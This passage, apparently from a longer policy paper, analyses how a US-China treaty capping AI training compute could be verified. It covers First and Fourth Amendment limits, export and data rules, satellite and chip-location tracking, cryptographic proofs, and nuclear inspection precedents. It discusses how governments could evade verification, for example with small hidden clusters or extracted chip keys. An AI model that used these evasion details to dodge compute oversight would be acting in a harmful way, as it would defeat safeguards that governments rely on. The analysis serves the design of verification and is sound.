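An expiry date reassures senators that a mistake will not last. SALT I ran for five years, and the naval treaty for almost fifteen. An AI limit could run for three years and lapse unless Congress renewed it. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the danger, but they doubt it would be enough. Each government would also prepare to resume large training runs when the limit expired. With 100,000 H100s, a country could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP within a month of that date,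 so the agreement should require the two governments to decide on renewal at least six months before it.

A right to withdraw quickly offers similar reassurance. The INF Treaty allowed a party to leave on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. An AI agreement could shorten the notice to 90 days, keep the limit in force during that period, and drop the MIRI draft's requirement that a departing country surrender its clusters. Fast withdrawal most benefits the country with the most chips, since it can build a larger model sooner after leaving. China would therefore have reason to ask for a longer notice period or for something else in exchange.

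Congress could also avoid an international promise. A 1992 law barred American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India did so in May 1998, which lifted the ban, but the United States did not resume testing. An AI statute could set a ceiling or a waiting period that applied only while the president certified that China enforced an equivalent one. Americans would make every decision, and condition 25 would not apply, because the United States would have no obligation to other countries.

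China would get less from matching laws than from a treaty, since Congress could repeal the American statute at any time. The United States would get no right to inspect anything in China. Seismographs around the world detected India's nuclear tests, but no similar signal would reveal that a Chinese company had skipped its 60-day wait. The seventeen senators admitted that they did not know how consistently China applies its existing AI rules. Matching laws would therefore work better for limits on things outsiders can observe, such as the number of large data centers, than for a waiting period inside a company.

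## Monitoring of code, models and research

To check that a company is respecting a waiting period or a limit on training, someone has to learn what its computers are doing. That person may also see trade secrets, customers' files or unpublished science. American law gives very little protection to a data center's electricity readings and a great deal to a scientist's paper, so a drafter needs to know what kind of information the agreement requires access to. The table lists kinds of monitoring from least to most intrusive.

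| What a monitor sees | What it could reveal | Main legal objection |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | How busy the site is | Business privacy, a weak claim |
| Chip activity | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Trade secrets, mostly minor |
| Training code | The developer's methods | Trade secrets; export rules |
| Training data | Sources, and personal information about many people | Trade secrets; data-transfer rules |
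| Model weights | The whole model, ready to copy | Trade secrets; export rules |
| User conversations | Customers' private lives and business | Fourth Amendment; privacy statutes |
| Researchers' work and interviews | Unpublished ideas | Free speech; self-incrimination |

Monitoring a data center's electricity use raises few legal problems. In a 2018 case from Naperville, Illinois, a federal appeals court held that a city utility searched people's homes by recording their electricity use every 15 minutes, but found the search reasonable, partly because the city was not looking for evidence of crimes. Data centers have a weaker claim to privacy than homes. Inspecting code raises more serious objections.

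### Is code speech?

Technology companies often argue that the First Amendment protects code, and they rely on three appeals court cases. Professor Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code for an encryption method, but export rules required him to get a license first. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one, because cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place.

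In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit treated all source code as protected speech and compared it to a musical score. Because code also has practical effects, the court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial government interest and a reasonably close fit between that interest and the law. The Second Circuit applied the same test in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001) and upheld a law against distributing a program for unlocking DVDs. It accepted that programmers can communicate through the program's code, but upheld the law because it targeted what the code could make a computer do.

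The Third Circuit took a narrower view in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to residents without a manufacturer's license. The judges held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone who invokes it must show that the law burdens an expressive use of the code. They also rejected the comparison with music, because a score cannot carry out a task merely by being written. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

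All four cases involved people who wanted to share code. An inspector who reads a developer's code does not stop anyone from writing or publishing it, so the cases give the developer little reason to refuse an inspection. They would matter more if the agreement barred companies from releasing models. A person cannot read a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as an argument. Under the Third Circuit's test, a scientist who publishes weights for others to study would have a better claim than a company that only sells access to a model.

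A company might argue instead that a training limit prevents a future model from speaking. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that social media companies express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a concurrence whether that holds when a company leaves the choices to an AI. *The Listener's First Amendment* recounts how a federal court in Florida relied on her question in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit over a teenager's suicide. The court said it was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech, and FIRE, a free-speech group, attacked that position in a brief. The case settled with the question unresolved. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) argues that the First Amendment protects many chatbot outputs.

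Even if Lyons is right, a limit on computation would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, because it would apply regardless of a model's output. In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it shut down in the United States. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny. Congress wanted to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users, a reason unrelated to anyone's message. A developer could cite Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983), in which the Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. But that tax singled out the press, and a FLOP limit would apply to a large model whatever content its developer wanted it to produce.

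### Forced disclosure and trade secrets

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, and Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that judges choose among three tests. Laws that dictate what someone must say normally face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Commercial speech gets intermediate scrutiny. Purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about a product may get a more lenient review, called Zauderer after a 1985 case.

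In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to block AB 2013, though he thought xAI might still win. On November 18 the company asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him, and the court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

An agreement would mostly require reports to officials rather than to the public, but a US court might block the requirement even if the reports were confidential. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online services report in confidence to the state's attorney general on the risks their products posed to children. The court objected that the law required companies to give opinions about harm. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. An inspector should therefore ask how many FLOP and which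 techniques a run used, but not whether the developer considers its model dangerous. Other countries would then not learn whether the people who know the model best consider it dangerous, although they could still ask to test it.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection to letting anyone read code, data or weights. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The leading case is Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984). Monsanto had given the EPA health and safety data on its pesticides, and the agency could use the data to judge competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay for revealing them.

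Whether the government had to pay Monsanto depended on the law in force when the company submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so revealing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978, companies knew from the statute what the EPA might disclose. Monsanto chose to submit data on those terms in return for permission to sell pesticides, so it could not later claim a taking.

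Congress could therefore reduce what it owes by specifying exactly what inspectors may see before any company applies for a training permit. This approach has limits, since in Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002) another appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made cigarette companies hand over ingredient lists the state could publish. xAI's challenge to California's AI training data law has been less successful so far. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes Judge Bernal's finding that xAI's property claim was unlikely to succeed as pleaded. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the company had not identified its secrets specifically enough, although the judge accepted that datasets could qualify as trade secrets.

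A secret can survive an inspection if the few people who see it keep quiet, but the MIRI draft makes that unlikely. It allows challenge inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but its rule on unfiltered sharing with Washington and Beijing weakens that limit. A Chinese agency that learned an American training method this way could share it with Chinese companies, and compensation from Washington would not restore the secret. A drafter should remove the sharing rule and have inspectors report only their conclusions, though each government would then have to trust those conclusions without seeing the raw evidence.

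### Cloud customers and their conversations

Many organizations train and run models on rented chips. The cloud provider knows who they are, how many chips they use and what they pay, and it may also store their files. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in United States v. Miller (1976) and to dialed telephone numbers in Smith v. Maryland (1979).

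Carpenter v. United States (2018) limited the doctrine. The Court held that the police had conducted a search by obtaining a week of phone company records showing which cell towers a phone had used. In June 2026 the Court went further in Chatrie v. United States, a case about a bank robbery in Virginia. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the police had asked Google which phones were near the scene and then obtained about two hours of location data on some of them. The government argued that obtaining data for so short a period was not a search, and it lost, six to three.

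Justice Elena Kagan compared the location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that her reasoning could extend to Amazon purchases and search histories. The Court did not overrule Miller or Smith.

For cloud computing, these cases suggest a distinction between records about an account and the material a customer keeps in it. An invoice for 2,000 chips in March resembles the bank records in Miller, so the customer probably could not object if an official saw it. The provider could still demand a chance to contest the request, as the Los Angeles hotels did. A customer's code, datasets and conversations with a chatbot resemble the emails and documents in Kagan's list. Detailed logs of chip activity fall in between, since they might show that a law firm used AI all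 night but not what it asked. Carpenter and Chatrie both concerned the movements of individuals, and neither settled how much protection a corporation gets when it rents computers.

This distinction suits an agreement about large training runs, because account records would show which customers had rented enough chips for one. Monitors could then seek consent or a warrant for those few customers, and would have no reason to read what millions of people type into a chatbot.

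### Why a research ban is harder

The MIRI draft would restrict research as well as chips. It would bar anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, and would require governments to monitor a second category, controlled research, and make it available for review. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences.

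Courts would normally apply strict scrutiny to a publication ban because it restricts papers for what they say, whereas a chip limit regulates machines for reasons unrelated to their owners' beliefs. Requiring scientists to submit papers for review before publication would also be a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In Near v. Minnesota (1931), the Supreme Court said the government could use prior restraints only in exceptional cases, such as to stop publication of troopships' sailing dates. In New York Times v. United States (1971), it let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not justified stopping them.

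The closest case to an AI research ban is United States v. Progressive (1979). The journalist Howard Morland had worked out much of the hydrogen bomb's design from unclassified sources and interviews, and The Progressive, a small magazine, planned to print his article. The Atomic Energy Act made such information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article, writing that a mistaken ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar information. As Scher and colleagues note, the Supreme Court therefore never decided whether this "born secret" rule is constitutional.

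Supporters of an AI research ban could use Warren's argument almost unchanged, since they also fear human extinction, but they would struggle to prove it about a particular paper. Morland described one weapon, whereas AI methods usually improve by small steps. If a thousand papers contributed equally to the threefold yearly gain that MIRI assumes, each would cut the computation needed by about 0.1 percent. A judge could not easily find that one such paper threatened immediate disaster, even though together they would undermine the training limit. A discovery as large as the transformer would be a better candidate for such a finding, but its importance may be clear only after people have built on it.

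Courts have given the government more power to regulate teaching when it is provided to a dangerous group. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist organizations, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. But the ban left people free to speak and write independently of those groups. The ruling might support a law against coaching an outlaw AI project, but not one against a university course open to everyone.

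Congress would have a stronger legal position if it regulated experiments. It could require a permit for any experiment above a certain size, decline to fund prohibited topics, and make confidentiality a condition of a large training permit. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writings for review, but a court might be less willing to enforce such a promise from a private laboratory. Scientists may also voluntarily refrain from some experiments, as biologists did after the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA.

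None of this would stop an American professor from publishing a more efficient training method. China could suppress such papers at home, so it would be giving up more than the United States, though less than it might seem, because Chinese laboratories could read the American papers too. Both governments would have to lower the training ceiling sooner to make up for the published improvements.

If Congress made prohibited research a crime, the Fifth Amendment would let researchers refuse to answer interview questions that might incriminate them. Under Kastigar v. United States (1972), the government can compel answers if it promises not to use them, or evidence derived from them, in a prosecution. That promise would not bind China, and in United States v. Balsys (1998) the Supreme Court held that fear of a foreign prosecution does not justify refusing to answer. An American official should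 therefore ask the questions, from a list that both governments have approved. The Chinese side could not then press a nervous witness, so it would depend more on whistleblowers.

### American laws that would block a Chinese inspector

Even where the Constitution permits an inspection, existing law may forbid it if the inspector is Chinese. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An engineer in Virginia could break the law by showing an inspector such code without a license. Published work is exempt, and much AI software is not on the control list, but the list changes. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of some unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule that added them.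 An agreement should create its own exception, as the export regulations already do for items used in official OPCW inspections.

A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts dealings that give China, or people under its control, access to sensitive data on many Americans. It applies to genomic data on more than 100 people and to health or financial data on more than 10,000. A training dataset could easily exceed those numbers. The rule mainly covers commercial dealings, and it exempts any that federal law or an international agreement authorizes, so it might not block an inspection. But violations can be crimes, and no company will want to risk prosecution to find out whether the exemption applies. Congress should state in the implementing statute which data the inspectors may see.

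The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also protects user conversations. It generally bars providers from handing over the contents of customers' communications without legal process from an American authority. A 2018 law lets foreign governments request these contents directly from providers if they have made a special agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have made such agreements, but China has not.

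Congress could change all three rules, but some changes would be much harder to defend than others. A senator could quote the TikTok decision against any clause that let Chinese officials read chatbot conversations. An exception for supervised review of training code would be easier to justify. China would need exceptions too, because its 2021 Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without the government's approval.

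### Checks that reveal less

Governments could use some privacy-protecting checks immediately, such as having inspectors review code on site, on a computer with no network connection, and take nothing out of the room. American courts often use this arrangement in patent cases, and Microsoft agreed in 2003 to let Chinese officials examine the source code of Windows. Inspectors could still remember what they read, and a valuable training method may fit on a page. The agreement could bar them from working for AI developers for several years, but it could not stop a government from questioning its own inspectors when they return.

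A ban on access to user content is also usable today, because it needs only a legal rule and ordinary access controls. It would answer most of the privacy objection, but it would hide violations in which someone uses a permitted model for forbidden research. Scher and colleagues considered this a modest danger in August 2025, when existing models did not clearly seem capable of such work. Amodei's warnings in 2026 suggest that the danger has grown. Companies could search their own users' conversations for prohibited research and report the number of cases, but other governments would have to trust the count.

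Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe another check that needs no access to code. Inspectors would divide chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Suppose the outside connection carries one megabyte a second. At four bytes for each token, the word fragment that a language model produces, that is enough to deliver 250,000 tokens a second. But groups that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one full exchange would take:

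100 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 1 million bytes per second = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days

A conventional training run needs many thousands of exchanges of data, so groups of chips joined by a slow connection could not work together efficiently. The slow connection would also make it harder to steal the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connection speed would require only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to check the cables. Newer training methods that exchange less data would make the limit less effective. A single group of 128 H100s could also reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, at the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier. If the agreement set the training limit at 10^26 FLOP instead, the group would need about 60 years to reach it.

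Operators could also account for how they used their chips. At the same utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so an operator who explained 95 percent of them would leave 360,000 unexplained. Two months of unexplained hours would be enough for a banned run, so inspectors would have to add them up over time. Operators can keep such records now, but proving them accurate without revealing what the chips were computing is much harder.

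A device that returns only yes or no would limit how much information monitoring reveals. In the 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA experts began developing instruments that could measure plutonium inside a closed container and show only a green or red light. They built prototypes, but the governments never put them into regular use. An AI version could rerun a random piece of declared work and report only whether the result matched. Each answer would carry at most one bit of information, so 10,000 answers would carry at most 1,250 bytes, compared with 200 billion bytes for the weights of the model in the earlier example. The questions would still need advance approval, because even one bit can reveal whether a company uses a particular secret technique.

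The host has to believe that the device will not leak its secrets, and the inspector has to believe that the host has not rigged the device to falsely report compliance. Scher and Thiergart call the computing facilities that both sides would have to trust "a tall order". They also discuss processors that protect data while running code approved by both sides. Simple versions of these processors were close to ready in 2024, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a major government.

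Cryptographic proofs could remove much of the need for a trusted machine. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could prove that a declared run stayed below the limit while keeping its code and data secret. But these proofs take a long time to produce. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues described in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its training took many thousands of steps. Proving a whole run of that size remains a research problem. A proof would also cover only the run that the developer declared, so inspectors would still have to find out what the site's other chips were doing.

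## Verification carried out by national governments and by hardware

Verifying an agreement involves looking for undeclared chips, collecting the records of declared ones and deciding whether the evidence shows a violation. The sovereignty objection is strongest when foreigners do all of this. An agreement could leave more of the work to American officials, or to devices attached to the chips, but China would then check itself the same way.

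| Arrangement | Who enters | Who sees the data | Who judges | What a cheating government could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country reports on itself | No outsider | Others see only the report | Each government judges itself | Almost anything that spies and satellites miss |
| A national authority inspects and shares results | Domestic inspectors | The authority; others get a summary | The authority | Any site the government tells it to ignore |
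| Two countries check each other | The rival's inspectors | The rival's government | Each judges the other | Undeclared sites |
| A regional or international inspectorate checks everyone | Its own staff | The inspectorate | Its staff report and member governments decide | Undeclared sites |
| Devices report automatically | Installers and repair crews | Whoever receives the readings | Software that both sides have approved, then officials | Chips without devices; tampering |

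American officials can get warrants, compel testimony and threaten prosecution, so a national authority is well placed to catch a company that hides a training run from its own government. It offers foreigners little assurance, though, if the government itself is cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "indirect verification" for outsiders relying on a domestic regulator, as they would under country-level certification. Harack, Trager and colleagues expect the country under inspection to prefer indirect checks and the country doing the checking to prefer direct ones. The United States and China would each be in both positions.

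### What satellites can detect

National technical means largely avoid the sovereignty objection, because a satellite can observe a country without its permission. The SALT I agreement relied on them entirely. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal its weapons from them. This was enough to monitor missile silos, which are large, fixed and have only one use.

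Satellites can also observe the construction of a data center, including its power lines and cooling equipment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe how these signs become harder to detect as a site gets smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about ten megawatts of heat, usually through cooling towers or large chillers, from a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. Such a site stands out from above, since only about 3 percent of small and mid-sized American commercial buildings have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image-recognition program that found every data center above ten megawatts in its sample and missed every one below.

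Electricity records also help identify data centers, which draw nearly constant power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified draw power in the same way. A foreign government would also need the local utility's cooperation to see the records.

Sales records reveal more than satellite images. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If a government actively hid a site, investigators could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster at the upper end of that range could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than this public research suggests.

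Harack and colleagues conclude that a country can use its own intelligence to learn the broad outline of a rival's computing, but that this is a poor way to enforce rules about what the computers do, because satellites cannot show what a computation is for. An AI agreement could still copy SALT I's ban on concealment and require both countries to leave the cooling equipment of large data centers visible from above. The United States would give up very little sovereignty by agreeing to this.

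### What the technical studies found

Checks on the computation itself need the host's cooperation. Scher and Thiergart surveyed methods that the United States and China could use to verify a bilateral agreement, and judged that most of them needed years of research. They also found that physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. For example, inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately. How much an agreement intrudes therefore depends partly on when it starts. An agreement that started next year would need more foreign inspectors in American buildings than one that started in 2031, if someone funded the research in the meantime.

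Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centers, partly because developers may be able to spread one training run across many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis supports this approach. They divide verification into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips, and they expect the last to fail first as the permitted cluster size falls. New chips are easier to track because TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory those processors need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

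Much of that tracking would take place abroad, where it would raise few American sovereignty objections. But Huawei's AI chips are made in Chinese factories, and China would be very unlikely to admit inspectors to them unless the United States admitted inspectors to TSMC's plant in Arizona.

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, say a government would have to prove that it had described its declared work truthfully, that its models and code met the rules, that it had accounted for all the chips in known data centers, and that it had no hidden data centers. A cheater would choose whichever claim was easiest to fake. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 percent of the time but a hidden site only 20 percent of the time, a government that wanted to cheat would build the hidden site.

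To make cheating harder, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, all six would catch

1 − 0.5^6 ≈ 98 percent

of violations. The three layers that rely on people would catch about 88 percent, and they could start soonest, since a determined government could probably defeat the others until research advances. But a government that can silence whistleblowers can probably coach the staff whom inspectors interview, so the layers would not fail independently. The methods also cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. They would suit a limit of 10^26 FLOP much better than MIRI's 10^24, which 1,000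 H100s could reach in about a month.

Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms improve fast and that armies use AI for secret work. They still concluded that governments could verify compliance with rules on data center computing after five years of serious effort, though not today. In their main design, an American company's computers would produce a cryptographic commitment for each piece of work, a short string that would expose any later change to the data without revealing the data itself. The company would later send the encrypted code and data to a neutral data center, perhaps in a third country, which the American and Chinese governments had both inspected and continued to monitor. Machines there would confirm that the material matched the commitment, run China's tests on it, release only the results and delete the rest.

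No Chinese official would see the code, and the company would keep control of its chips. But valuable American secrets would leave the country, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has publicly solved the security problems of such a building.

A more modest version already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data. Such tests depend on secure processors of the kind Scher and Thiergart discuss, which recent Nvidia chips provide through a feature called confidential computing. Harack thinks this protection is probably good enough for commercial models, but shares Scher and Thiergart's doubt that it could withstand an attack by a major power.

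Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions out of their analysis, but concede that these may become an obstacle before the technical limits do. They also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. They consider monitored sites secure because the operator can cut the power as a last resort, but Americans would want to know who could order the operator to do so.

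### A switch in foreign hands

Congress has been considering chip monitoring for a different purpose, to stop advanced AI chips from being smuggled to China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where these chips are. Under its strictest option, a chip would have to signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

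One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Virginia gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

10 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

An answer from Beijing would take more than 100 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the signal but can't speed it up, so the chip can never seem closer than it is. The check reveals only a rough location, and nobody has to enter the building. Scher and Thiergart warn that the key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it could answer from another machine near the server.

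The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who cosponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that could indicate which country a chip is in. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, cites working prototypes on H100s.

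Foster also wants to control whether the chips run. Before introducing an earlier proposal, he told Reuters that it would direct regulators to stop chips from starting up without a proper export license. In the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) supported licenses that expire and international cooperation on issuing them. Whoever renews an expiring license can shut the chips off by refusing to renew it.

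Nvidia opposes such switches, noting in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its processors also run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. It called proposals for built-in controls a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. China has made a similar complaint about American chips. In the summer of 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives over location tracking and other alleged risks in its H20 chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). An American senator could use the same argument against a device that China had helped design.

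How strong that argument is depends on who controls the licenses. Harack and colleagues consider three possibilities:

- **The host country.** The other side sees a reliable record of every license. The host can leave the agreement with its chips still running.
- **The other side.** Leaving becomes costly, but a foreign government could disable American chips during an unrelated dispute.
- **Several key holders.** They must agree before a chip can run. If the rule is unanimity, each of them has a veto.

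The Senate would probably accept only the first, and even that would need safeguards against abuse by the US government. The draft Chip Security Act offers a model because, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it bars features that could disable a chip without due process. China would lose the power to stop the United States from withdrawing, but it would still see which licenses American officials had issued before the withdrawal.

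A secret back door in a chip is harder to rule out than an openly declared off switch. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. New on-chip features would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. A separate device on a network cable can be much simpler, and the two countries could build it together in an older factory. With focused effort, they might design and install such devices within months. A device that can only copy traffic or measure power cannot turn anything off, so the governments would have to enforce the rules themselves. That is slower, but it leaves the decision with people whom Americans can hold responsible.

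### Inspectors from the neighborhood

Regional nuclear inspection in Europe and South America is a compromise between self-inspection and inspection by outsiders. In 1957 six countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community, Euratom, which has its own inspectors. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty later required IAEA inspections, Euratom members without nuclear weapons did not want two sets of inspections. Under an agreement that took effect in 1977, Euratom inspects and the IAEA verifies its findings, partly by taking its own measurements. Since 1992 they have shared more equipment and divided up more of the work, but the IAEA still draws its own conclusions.

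Brazil and Argentina are a closer parallel to the United States and China, because they were rivals and both had run secret nuclear programs. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, that sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. An agreement signed later that year brought in the IAEA to check both countries. Even so, in 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels to protect the technology, and the IAEA settled for a partial view.

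An AI agreement could have the American authority inspect American data centers jointly with a small international team that may take its own measurements and reach its own verdict. Without those rights, the team would only be endorsing what Washington told it. A joint inspectorate can also become an excuse for refusing anything stricter. Brazil and Argentina have one, and neither had accepted an Additional Protocol by 2025. In 2011 the main nuclear exporters agreed to treat their joint system as a temporary substitute for the protocol. Euratom had the advantage that its members were already partners in other matters. The United States and China are not, so each would rely more heavily on the international team.

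### The protocol Washington refused

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and after joining it the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons program. In the 1990s Britain, Russia and the United States tried reciprocal visits. Western experts toured Russian civilian sites and Russians toured Pfizer plants in the United States, but the effort broke down over access to military sites.

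Meanwhile, the convention's members negotiated a protocol with mandatory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States could not support it. The Bush administration argued that the protocol would not catch cheaters and would put biodefense work and companies' secrets at risk. That December, John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

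The administration's concern about cheaters was reasonable, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some specialists increasingly doubt that true verification is possible, and that talks on it have largely stagnated since 2001. But the refusal also had a drawback, because the State Department has accused Russia of keeping an offensive biological program and no treaty gives American inspectors the right to check.

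President Trump reopened the subject in September 2025, when he told the United Nations that his administration would enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel, who found no further American action by early December 2025. AI might help analysts compare public reports and spot anomalies, but Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* explains that it cannot create a verification regime without the members' agreement. The proposal to use software instead of inspectors did not satisfy every sovereignty critic. The New American's *Trump Pushes UN-Backed AI System to Enforce Bioweapons Ban* complained that the president had attacked "destructive globalism" and then taken a proposal to a globalist body.

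### Reciprocity

The United States cannot demand verification measures in China that it refuses to allow at home. If only American officials may enter American data centers, China will admit only its own officials to Chinese ones. If the United States rejects network taps as back doors, China can do the same.

If both countries refused inspections equally, the United States would be hurt more, because outsiders can already learn a great deal about American data centers from building permits, company filings, lawsuits and local newspapers. Information about China is scarcer, and one worldwide count of data centers that Koopmanschap and Barten use probably missed some Chinese sites. Engineers who report violations also risk more in China, where they may go to prison, than in the United States, where they may lose their jobs. Weak inspection rules would therefore leave the Chinese government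 knowing more about American data centers than the US government knows about Chinese ones.

American intelligence may be good enough to detect a large building, but not to identify the computation inside it.

Reciprocal rules do not have to be identical. At Votkinsk, American inspectors X-rayed railcars because a permitted missile resembled a banned one, while the Soviet inspectors at Magna only measured cargo. An AI agreement could similarly require extra sensors wherever a country's chips lacked reliable security features, which might mean more sensors in China. China would accept this only if the rule were based on the hardware and also applied to American sites with the same weakness.

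*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) recommends exercises in which experts look for ways to evade verification. The United States could use one to test each restriction it wants on inspectors. An American team would try to hide a forbidden training run in Nevada under the proposed rules, and another would try to find it using only the information that Washington could expect to get from China. If the second team failed, senators would know before insisting on the restriction that it could keep the United States from detecting a similar run in China.

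## How Washington has answered foreign and UN rules for AI

No government has yet asked the United States to admit AI inspectors, so nobody knows which features of an agreement its current leaders would refuse. The best recent evidence is how they have responded since 2025 to other governments' rules and to proposals at the UN.

### The quarrel with Brussels

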